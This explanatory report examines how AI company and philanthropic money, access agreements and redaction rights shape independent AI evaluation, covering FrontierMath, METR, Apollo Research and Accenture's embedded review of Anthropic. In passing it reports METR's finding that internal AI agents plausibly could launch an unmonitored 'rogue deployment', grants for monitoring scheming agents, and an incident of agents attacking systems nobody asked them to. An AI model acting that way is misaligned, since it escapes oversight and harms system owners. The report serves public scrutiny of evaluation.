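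Errors in FrontierMath's problems have so far done more demonstrable damage to the benchmark than its sponsor has. Epoch AI first estimated that 7 percent of the problems contained errors. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. A month later it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the benchmark, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. All the scores above come from the uncorrected version.

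The errors probably also affected forecasts. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) estimated that 20 percent of the problems were likely to be out of reach for the models of the time, after allowing for errors in 10 percent of the problems. If the true error rate was several times higher, some problems seemed too hard for AI only because the benchmark's answer was wrong.

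### How Epoch AI works with companies now

Epoch AI now promises to disclose every research sponsorship and data-access agreement with industry, and to tell contributors about them before they start work. Its public client list includes Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2026 OpenAI also commissioned an audit of the FrontierMath data, so its money may well have helped to find the errors. That year it also commissioned a verifier (a tool for checking answers) for a newer project, FrontierMath: Open Problems. The charity Schmidt Sciences had funded that project's pilot.

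Epoch AI's list shows that OpenAI is a repeat customer, but not how much Epoch AI depends on it. The list gives amounts for nearly all donations but not for the work companies commission, and it may omit engagements worth less than $30,000. The donations with stated amounts total about $50 million since 2022, including roughly $48 million from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI could therefore probably survive losing OpenAI's business, which makes bad terms easier to refuse.

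Epoch AI prefers partners that make important decisions about AI and that it can learn from. This is sensible for a group that wants its work to influence decisions, but it gives AI companies an advantage over trade unions or patients' groups with questions about AI, because few of those groups affect how the technology develops.

A company can pay for a test on much better terms than those of the first FrontierMath contract. In July 2025 xAI paid Epoch AI to test its Grok 4 model and supplied free computing credits. Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish every result. Grok 4 solved 2 percent of the Tier 4 problems, partly because technical faults spoiled 8 of the 48 attempts, and Epoch AI published the score with an explanation. OpenAI likewise gave free credits for an experiment in which Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times. Epoch AI reached an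 unflattering conclusion, estimating that GPT-5 would never solve more than half the problems in Tiers 1 to 3, however many attempts it had.

### Research inside AI companies

Companies also employ their own researchers, who can study unreleased models and records of how millions of people use the released ones. The company pays their salaries and decides what they may publish.

Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's economic research team, resigned in September 2025. In December, WIRED reported that his farewell message described a conflict between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other team member also left. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reports that WIRED's anonymous sources believed that OpenAI preferred favourable findings and had become more cautious about publishing work on economic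 harms such as job losses. The team had recently reported one favourable finding, that AI saves the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

OpenAI denied suppressing research and said that it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that it is "not just a research institution" and that people expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes of the technology it releases. One can read this as a call to solve problems as well as describe them, but an economist whose paper predicts job losses might also read it as a reason to delay publishing until the company has a solution to announce.

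The evidence here is weaker than in the FrontierMath case, because the reports rest on unnamed sources and an internal message and do not identify a finished paper that OpenAI blocked. They do show who has power over the team. Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, whom Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* describes as an expert on damage control. An economist who knows this can drop an awkward question before there is a paper to reject.

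Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research, had made a related complaint when he left in October 2024. He wrote that OpenAI was so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that it was "hard for me to publish on all the topics that are important to me". That describes the effect of many cautious reviewers more than a ban. Each may have a good reason to delay or soften a paper, such as privacy, legal risk or an upcoming launch, and the most sensitive papers will attract the most objections. OpenAI also disbanded Brundage's team, which prepared for highly capable AI, and divided its staff among other teams, Fortune (2024) reported.

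In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had tightened its vetting of research papers. The changes included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images), meant to stop competitors from benefiting. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. A wish to look good could explain withholding the results about Google's models, but not those about OpenAI's. If companies withhold findings about each other's faults as well as their own, competition between them will not bring those faults to light.

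The dispute at DeepMind has since spread from papers to what employees may say in public. In November 2026, staff in London objected to legally binding limits on speaking about AI, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026).

Researchers who want to publish can change jobs, which should discourage companies from being too strict. But moving to another AI company protects open research only if that company has looser rules. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind had been losing researchers to rivals, and that analysts at the data firm Zeki thought its publication rules might have made it less attractive. Zeki found that 25 percent of the people who left in the previous year went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI have sought control over what outside evaluators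 publish (Stan, 2026).

An AI company can gain from alarming research as well as from reassuring research, so a bleak conclusion does not prove that its author is independent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate much white-collar work. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to shape regulation in its own favour. The accusation may or may not be fair, but it describes one way a company could benefit from alarming findings.

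The scores in a launch announcement depend on choices that readers cannot see. When OpenAI launched its Astra model in September 2026, it published a comparison with other models. Fortune (2026) saved copies of the page and found that a score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8 to 78 percent within three hours of the first copy, then rose to 83 percent by the next day. The score for OpenAI's own older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 83 to 80.5 percent and back. A spokesperson said that adjustments between draft and final versions are normal, but Fable's score changed after publication. Because the changes went in both directions, they look more like haste than a plan to embarrass a rival. Still, for a few hours, a reader comparing the models could have been wrong about Anthropic's score by several points.

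### Grants to outside researchers

An AI company that wants more credible research can pay outsiders to do it. Companies can also pool their money in a shared fund, so that no single company chooses the recipients. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four philanthropic donors did this in late 2023 with the AI Safety Fund, which raised over $10 million. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that shared more than $5 million, an average of over $450,000 each. Apollo Research received a grant for a system to monitor AI agents that scheme against their users, and SecureBio received one for tests of whether agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm.

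The fund was more independent when it began. The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, managed it until 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, which the four companies founded, then took over. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles in AI safety and security. It announced no new contributions with that plan, so the fund appears to be winding down.

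The fund is also small for this field. Four of the world's richest AI developers and their philanthropic partners put in "over $10 million", while Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI alone $22.7 million in October 2026. The fund's managers chose the topics, asking for proposals on biological and cyber threats, the evaluation of agents, and synthetic content. These are serious dangers, but a researcher who wanted to study emotional dependence on chatbots or AI's effect on wages would have had to find money elsewhere.

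OpenAI has a separate programme for economists, the Economic Research Exchange. Its published terms offer the lead researchers $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for an assistant (OpenAI, 2026). A two-month project would bring in $40,000 and a year-long one $115,000. The researchers also get data on how people use OpenAI's products, which they couldn't buy elsewhere, under a confidentiality agreement.

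The suggested questions are tough for an AI company, and include which occupations will lose jobs, who is failing to benefit from AI, and whether AI concentrates economic power in a few firms. Researchers design and analyse the study independently. But they must share interim findings with OpenAI's economists and coordinate publication through a company review for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context".

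Privacy review is necessary when the data describe real people, but review for "appropriate context" is much vaguer. Suppose an economist finds that firms using ChatGPT hired 5 percent fewer junior staff. A reviewer might usefully ask for a sentence noting that the same firms raised wages, or could keep asking for changes until the paper was no longer timely. The published terms are preliminary, and a final contract could limit the review to privacy and factual errors. It would also help to let researchers publish without approval after a fixed deadline.

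Another grant scheme, for research on teenagers and AI, shows how a company can protect a study's conclusions while influencing its subject. OpenAI judges proposals partly on whether they can produce trustworthy findings, even ones unfavourable to AI companies. It also says it may favour research involving ChatGPT. This could help researchers learn about the product most teenagers use, but it leaves less money for studying smaller chatbots that might be more harmful.

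### The case for company money

Refusing all money from AI companies would also have drawbacks. Epoch AI had approached several funders before it agreed terms with OpenAI, and it says that building a benchmark of this quality takes substantial resources. A donor might have paid for FrontierMath instead, but a version without OpenAI might have been smaller or later. Coefficient Giving had given Epoch AI $4.1 million in general support in April 2024, seven months before the benchmark appeared, but that money had to cover everything else Epoch AI did. The benchmark has also been useful to people with no connection to OpenAI, since Epoch AI tests competitors' models on it and publishes the scores.

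Companies also contribute knowledge. Their engineers know which tests current models pass easily, and outsiders may waste months on a question that the company has already settled. Some evidence exists only inside the company. Epoch AI could publish GPT-5.4's results promptly because OpenAI let it test the model before release, and no university can observe how people use ChatGPT at scale unless OpenAI shares the records. But these are mainly reasons for companies to cooperate with researchers, since a company can share data or access without paying the researcher or reviewing the paper.

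The fairness argument is stronger. If an AI company creates a risk, the company and its customers should pay to study it, not charities or taxpayers. Otherwise the product looks cheaper than it is, and the company has less reason to make it safe. Car makers pay for crash tests on the same principle. But while fairness requires the company to pay, it doesn't entitle the company to choose the question, own the results or decide when the public learns who paid.

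## Can outside evaluators publish what they find inside AI companies?

Outside evaluators can now publish their main conclusions about some AI companies, but the companies still decide how much of the supporting evidence the public sees. They have this power because evaluators, even those that refuse company money, need permission to test unreleased models or read internal records.

AI companies do not give every outside evaluator access to their models. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, as Ruberry reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI either. A company may have good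 reasons to turn down a particular evaluator, but the refusal leaves that evaluator with nothing to publish, even if the company censors nothing.

### METR's money and its access

METR can afford to turn down money from AI companies. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*.

In an earlier fundraising post, METR said it was open to donations from the companies' employees if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. It listed these donations, along with free access to models, as examples of its own conflicting incentives. METR now accepts nothing that an employee of a frontier AI company gives or directs. Under the old limit, employees, who often own shares in their companies, could have given up to about $35 million of the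 $71 million. The new rule, as worded, still allows donations from former employees and outside investors, who may also own shares.

METR says its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose the rest in its assessments. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes one such disclosure, which mentions that some METR staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. The disclosure alerts readers to possible bias, but they still cannot know how much, if at all, these ties affected a conclusion.

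Donors can pay for METR's staff and computers, but not for access to AI companies' internal models. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and confidential information about how the companies use them, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run by themselves without people knowing. Researchers with only the released models could not have concluded this with much confidence, and any of the four companies could have declined to take part.

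Access also obliges METR to keep secrets. Under the rules it described in February 2026, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers who work on an unreleased model may know which company made it, and they refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff may use only public information when they comment on AI companies. They also avoid confirming that they lack access to something, because outsiders could then work out what they do have access to. The policy lists forecasting on public prediction markets as an easy way to leak inside information.

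Few companies would give METR access without precautions like these, but the precautions make METR's silence hard to interpret. If METR has published nothing about a new model, it may not have tested the model, may have found nothing worrying, or may have found something it cannot discuss.

This matters when METR advises governments. On 30 September 2026 its president, Chris Painter, testified to a US Senate subcommittee at a hearing on attacks by AI agents. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) covers similar risks across the industry as well as an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Painter told the senators that policymakers need reliable, factual information about what people have observed from AI systems. METR is unusually well placed to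 supply it, but an employee who had seen worrying behaviour in an unreleased model would normally have to leave it out of an answer to a senator.

### A paid evaluator: Apollo Research

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, thinks evaluators should charge for their work. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says the organisation generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price. Apollo wants evaluation to grow into a working industry modelled on larger, older ones, but leaves open whether other ways of paying might be better later.

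Apollo has four safeguards. It refuses work if the payment depends on the result, and it refuses work that would misrepresent its research. It takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in an organisation takes no part in evaluating it.

The rule on payment stops a company from offering a bonus for a reassuring report, but the company can still reward one with another contract. The ban on separate grants addresses the same worry that consulting fees raise in auditing. The ban is harder to apply to pooled money, such as Apollo's grant from the AI Safety Fund, because no single company made the grant. The rule on financial interests would not cover friendships like those METR discloses.

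Apollo starts every new project at its strictest level of secrecy and needs a reason to relax it. It also removes sensitive information from what it publishes. Both practices are meant to keep dangerous details from people who might misuse them. Under these norms, Apollo itself weighs the benefits of sharing against the risks, but a client's contract could add further limits.

Apollo loses both a fee and access when a company stops working with it, whereas METR would lose only access. But readers can judge dependence on a fee more easily than dependence on access, because they can ask what share of Apollo's income comes from one client. It is hard to tell what share of METR's work depends on staying on good terms with Anthropic.

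### Moving evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having a team of outside evaluators work inside it on an ongoing basis, with access close to an employee's. He also called on governments to require the same of Anthropic's competitors. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

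Amodei said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).

The argument for embedding evaluators in AI companies is that they can see much that outsiders miss. Suppose a company promises to delay a release if a model fails a safety test, and later announces that the model passed. An outsider who receives the finished model can repeat the test. Someone inside could also learn that the model failed the first three attempts, that an engineer objected to the fourth, and that a manager overruled the objection. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators can watch models take shape in training, follow release decisions and speak directly to employees.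 They could therefore catch selective testing and reporting, which outsiders find hard to detect.

Anthropic announced its first such agreement, with the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which will include testing models and their safeguards and assessing whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Spread evenly, $1 billion would be $200 million a year, almost three times what METR's donors committed in six months, though Anthropic need not spend all of its share with Accenture.

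Anthropic pays Accenture, the firm that will evaluate it. Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), but no settled system of that kind exists yet. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. Anthropic presents this as an advantage because Accenture knows how organisations use AI. It is also a reason for caution, because Accenture could lose business if a report frightened those organisations away from AI.

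Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but Faculty probably has more at stake, just as the partner in charge of an audit can have more to lose than the firm.

### The dispute over publication

Agreeing on a contract proved harder than promising editorial independence. Reuters reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, citing two people who knew about the talks and did not want to be named. The sources said the companies feared that embedded staff would take trade secrets to competitors.

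One of them described two precautions under discussion. Company employees might watch the evaluators as they worked, and an evaluator embedded at one company might be barred from working at another at the same time. Both would make leaks less likely, but they would also weaken the evaluation. An employee who wants to report a problem will speak less freely if a colleague is listening. An evaluator confined to one company cannot compare it with a competitor, and has more to lose if that company ends the arrangement.

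According to Stan, both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that the account did not apply to all of its work. It said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learn how its models work.

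A new evaluator might well misread a test result, but Anthropic's staff could catch the mistake in a review without having the right to approve what the evaluator publishes. Anthropic could send comments, and the evaluator could publish them beside its own view if the two still disagreed. Anthropic's right of approval also applies to the firms with the least experience of standing up to it.

OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators may say when it has made large cuts. NPR reported that OpenAI's November pilot of embedded evaluation appeared to offer less access than promised.

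Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR evaluators could publish their conclusions without a company veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic could still require cuts to certain sensitive findings. Both accounts can be true, because a company can let evaluators publish any conclusion and still remove the evidence for it.

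The table compares METR's position with Accenture's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who pays? | METR's donors, while Anthropic supplies tokens, equipment and office space | Anthropic pays Accenture, which also invests its own money |
| Who may cut text? | Anthropic may remove non-public information but has no veto over conclusions | Anthropic may review and sign off reports, if it treats Accenture as a new firm |
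| On what grounds? | To protect confidential information that could help other AI developers | To avoid mistakes while new firms learn how its models work |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this standard better than Accenture does. The operational part is harder for any embedded team to meet, because the team works in the company's offices and on its computers, with models the company can switch off.

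Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Several evaluators could check one another's work if Anthropic shows them the same evidence and lets them publish their disagreements.

### What METR could publish in November

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power for training, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

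METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

Some of the evidence is public. Using Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI created to combine many benchmark scores, METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. It suggested that the difference may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

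They cannot do the same with most of the other evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it cut a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Some cuts were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

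The loss is greater because much of the missing evidence was ambiguous. METR says the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. Readers would lose little by taking METR's word for evidence that pointed clearly one way, but when experts can reasonably disagree, the public benefits from having more of them examine the evidence.

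The cuts did not stop METR from contradicting Anthropic. On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about a report Anthropic had released in August. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

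METR had also read a private version of the August report, in which Anthropic was less certain than in the public one. As Brinsa recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said in the public report that AI had boosted its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

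Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate, so it was not false. But someone who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily think the factor was 1.3 or 1.5, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Outsiders could not have spotted this framing without seeing the private report. This case is the best evidence so far that close access can improve what the public knows, even when the company controls the redactions.

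### Trade secrets and evidence of risk

Anthropic described its cuts to METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is serious, and it is not only commercial. If METR explained exactly how Anthropic had doubled its rate of progress, competitors could copy the method, and the industry might move faster than people can make its products safe. A company that expected to lose its secrets would also be less willing to let evaluators in, so the public would learn less.

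The same facts can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Someone familiar with past dealings between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. Evidence that reveals more about why a company is progressing so fast is also more valuable to its competitors. For example, METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration in Anthropic's research, perhaps about 80 percent. To check that, a reader would need to know how quickly Anthropic's staff and computing power had grown, because either could also have sped up the research. But Anthropic treats information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive.

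A company also has reasons to call merely embarrassing information a secret. Reuters notes that the talks over publication took place as AI companies sought valuations of a trillion dollars or more in possible stock market listings. Readers can seldom tell whether a company cut something to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 important documents contain trade secrets and 50 are embarrassing, with 20 in both groups. If the company cuts both groups, it removes 70 documents. Another company has trade secrets in 70 of its 100 documents and cuts only those. Both reports are missing 70 documents, although 30 of those the first company removed contained no trade secrets.

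Readers can get some idea of which case they are in from the remaining 30 documents. None of them is embarrassing in the first case, while about 15 are in the second, assuming that half of all the documents are embarrassing and that secrets are as common in those as in the rest. Anthropic does fairly well by this test, since it let METR publish the difference between the private and public reports and the view that its models might have crossed a warning threshold. Readers still cannot rule out that Anthropic cut something worse.

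Three changes to the terms would help without exposing many real secrets. An evaluator could say which cuts it considered unjustified, even if it could not say what they contained. It could give a range instead of an exact figure, such as a two- to fourfold increase in computing power. And it could publish the missing evidence after a fixed delay, because many technical secrets lose value as companies replace their models. Some secrets will stay valuable longer, so the company might need to ask for extensions, but it would have to give a reason each time.

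Better tests would also reduce the need for trust. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Other researchers who can repeat a test on the released model can check at least part of a result without seeing the company's records.

### Are evaluators without fees still dependent?

SE Gyges argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it was not meaningfully independent, had too few staff, and had only authority that Anthropic could take away. The essay compares METR with a financial auditor, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated someone at the client. Readers can now test some of these claims against the reports METR later published in November.

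METR's record does not suggest that it avoids criticising Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research. Anthropic still gave METR another private report to review that summer and employee-like access in the autumn.

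That is only one company's reaction, though, and Anthropic may gain from looking open to criticism. We also can't count the criticisms that evaluators decided not to make. The earlier condition for softening a report, r × V > e × C, shows how an evaluator could have a financial reason to hold back criticism even without a fee. Suppose a donor-funded evaluator would lose $3 million in donations if it lost access to a company, because it could no longer do the work its donors wanted. Softening a report raises its chance of keeping access by 20 percentage points, for an expected gain of $600,000. It would lose $20 million if donors found out, but the chance of that is 2 percent, so the expected loss from softening the report is $400,000, less than the expected gain.

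In this example, an evaluator no longer benefits from softening its conclusions once the chance of exposure passes 3 percent. Redactions lower that chance because outsiders cannot compare a mild conclusion with evidence they haven't seen. A company's power to cut evidence therefore weakens one of an evaluator's main reasons to be honest, even if the company makes every cut in good faith.

METR has some protection from this pressure. It has worked with several AI companies, so losing one would not end its work, and it can study released models without anyone's permission. Anthropic also announced METR's access publicly, so journalists would probably notice if it ended soon after a critical report. A company could more easily leave METR out of an unannounced project, and METR's rule against confirming what it lacks access to could help keep the exclusion quiet.

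The complaint about staff is partly justified. The November assessment took about 27 person-weeks, or roughly half a working year for one person, to study one question at one company. That was enough for METR to form its own view and find a discrepancy in Anthropic's reporting, but not to check continuously whether a company with thousands of employees was keeping all its safety commitments. The $71 million should help METR hire, but METR has said it has to compete for researchers with AI companies, whose pay has risen steeply. Some of its staff may also hope to work for those companies one day, which a policy on donations does not address.

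SE Gyges's strongest point is about authority. Government supervisors inside an American bank can order it to change its practices, and the bank cannot remove them after a bad report, but they usually keep their findings confidential. METR can publish its conclusions but cannot make Anthropic act on them or renew the arrangement.

Other institutions have begun to support the idea. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, AI companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Amodei (2026) went further in November, proposing embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A legal requirement would stop a company from sending all its evaluators away. But if the company could still choose its evaluators, it could legally replace a critical one with a more lenient one.

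## What do philanthropic donors do to the choice of questions?

Donors fund much of the research and testing that AI companies do not fund, including most of the budgets of METR and Epoch AI. They have no AI model to sell, so they have less reason than a company to want a reassuring result. But a few donors supply most of the money, and they mostly worry about the same dangers. A researcher whose question does not interest them may find nobody else to pay for it.

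### How concentrated is the money?

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates what 13 grantmakers gave to AI safety in 2025 and what they expect to give in 2026. Manifund, which runs a website where donors can fund projects directly, is one of the 13.

| Grantmaker | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Share of 2026 total | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | 54.0% | 0.292 |
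| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | 13.5% | 0.018 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | 10.8% | 0.012 |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 5.4% | 0.003 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | 5.4% | 0.003 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | 3.5% | 0.001 |
| Seven others (squared one by one) | $32m | $138m | 7.5% | 0.001 |
| Total | $566m | $1,852m | 100% | 0.330 |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave 72 percent (409/566) of the listed total in 2025, and its share for 2026 is 54 percent (1,000/1,852).

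Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of each participant's share. The sum is 1 if a single funder gives everything, and 1/n if n funders give equal amounts. It was 0.54 in 2025, close to what two equal funders would produce, and 0.33 in 2026, equivalent to three. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 0.18 is highly concentrated, though the guidelines are about companies that might raise prices, not donors.

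The 54 percent figure is rough because Coefficient's $1 billion covers all the catastrophic risks it works on, not just AI. If $600 million of it went to AI, Coefficient's share would be 600/1,452, or 41 percent, still by far the largest. The other 2026 figures are also uncertain. Manifund based its $250 million estimate for the OpenAI Foundation partly on the $130 million or more in grants that the foundation said in June it was finalising, and by November the foundation had not published a list of them. Without the foundation's money, and counting Coefficient's full $1 billion, Coefficient's share would be 62 percent. The apparent fall in concentration since 2025 therefore depends largely on money that outsiders cannot yet trace.

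Some money appears twice in the table because Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants. The table also leaves out some funding, such as Nvidia's promise of computing power worth $250 million over five years, and Coefficient's public database omits some of its largest grants.

The rows also list grantmakers, not the donors who fund them. Moskovitz is providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is providing the other $34 million. If all of Coefficient's money came from Moskovitz and Tuna, the couple would account for at least 56 percent of the 2026 total.

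### Calls for proposals and shared judges

Most of this money is hard to apply for. Only six of the 13 grantmakers take general applications, by Manifund's count, and those six expect to give $142 million in 2026, under 8 percent of the total. Coefficient usually finds recipients through its own research, but it also publishes calls for proposals that describe the research it wants to fund.

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start new AI safety organisations. Coefficient lists the initiatives it would like to see, offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million, and automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. An institute on AI and wages would not qualify, so the call leaves the same gap as the companies' AI Safety Fund.

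Coefficient also has interests beyond catastrophic risks. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a Coefficient call for work on AI and human wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. The call offered $10–30 million, equal to 1 to 3 percent of what Coefficient is allocating to catastrophic risks this year, and excluded projects to develop new AI tools for specific health problems. Calls like this can change what people study without anyone rejecting a proposal. For example, a scientist who had planned to build an AI tool for diagnosing malaria might instead propose a study of the risks of such tools.

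The calls reflect a belief about which risks deserve money. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the organisation took up AI safety about ten years ago because a disaster seemed improbable but enormously important. For example, a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would kill 10 million people is an expected loss of 100,000 lives, so by this reasoning preventing it takes priority over preventing a harm that is certain to kill 1,000. If the chance is really 0.001 percent, the expected loss is only 100 lives, and preventing the certain harm takes priority.

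Everything then depends on how likely the danger is, which nobody can measure directly. The same donors fund some of the researchers and forecasters who estimate it, and some of the journalists who report the estimates. The estimates may well be right. But a donor who overestimated the danger at the start would have fewer chances to find out, because sceptics would have received fewer grants.

Different grantmakers also share judges. In 2025, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, twelve people advised a single donor, Tallinn, on which grants to make. Two of them, Zvi Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, now also evaluate applications for Lightcone Commons, a new fund to which both Tallinn and Moskovitz contribute. The head of another fund in the table sits on the advisory board for Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. An applicant who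 fails to convince one of these people may be assessed by the same person at the next fund. The sum of squared shares doesn't capture this overlap, which matters because five evaluators who make the same errors are less useful than five who make different ones.

Recipients also judge one another. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 contested grants. One was FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that had named the fund among its main supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The opinions are not binding, and experts in a small field will inevitably know the applicants, but five of the nine organisations remain unnamed, so an applicant cannot check whether a competitor was among them.

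A fund that asks people with different priorities for recommendations can end up paying for different things than it expected. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, divides its recommenders into three tracks, called Main, Fairness and Freedom. It expected the Freedom track to receive $2–4 million in 2026, but the track received $31 million, more than twice as much as the Main track.

### Refusing a topic

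In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, announced that it would stop funding a few topics that made up less than 5 percent of its annual grants. These included the welfare of wild animals and of farmed invertebrates such as shrimp. Open Philanthropy's staff had also wanted to explore digital minds, the question of whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, but Good Ventures declined to fund that research.

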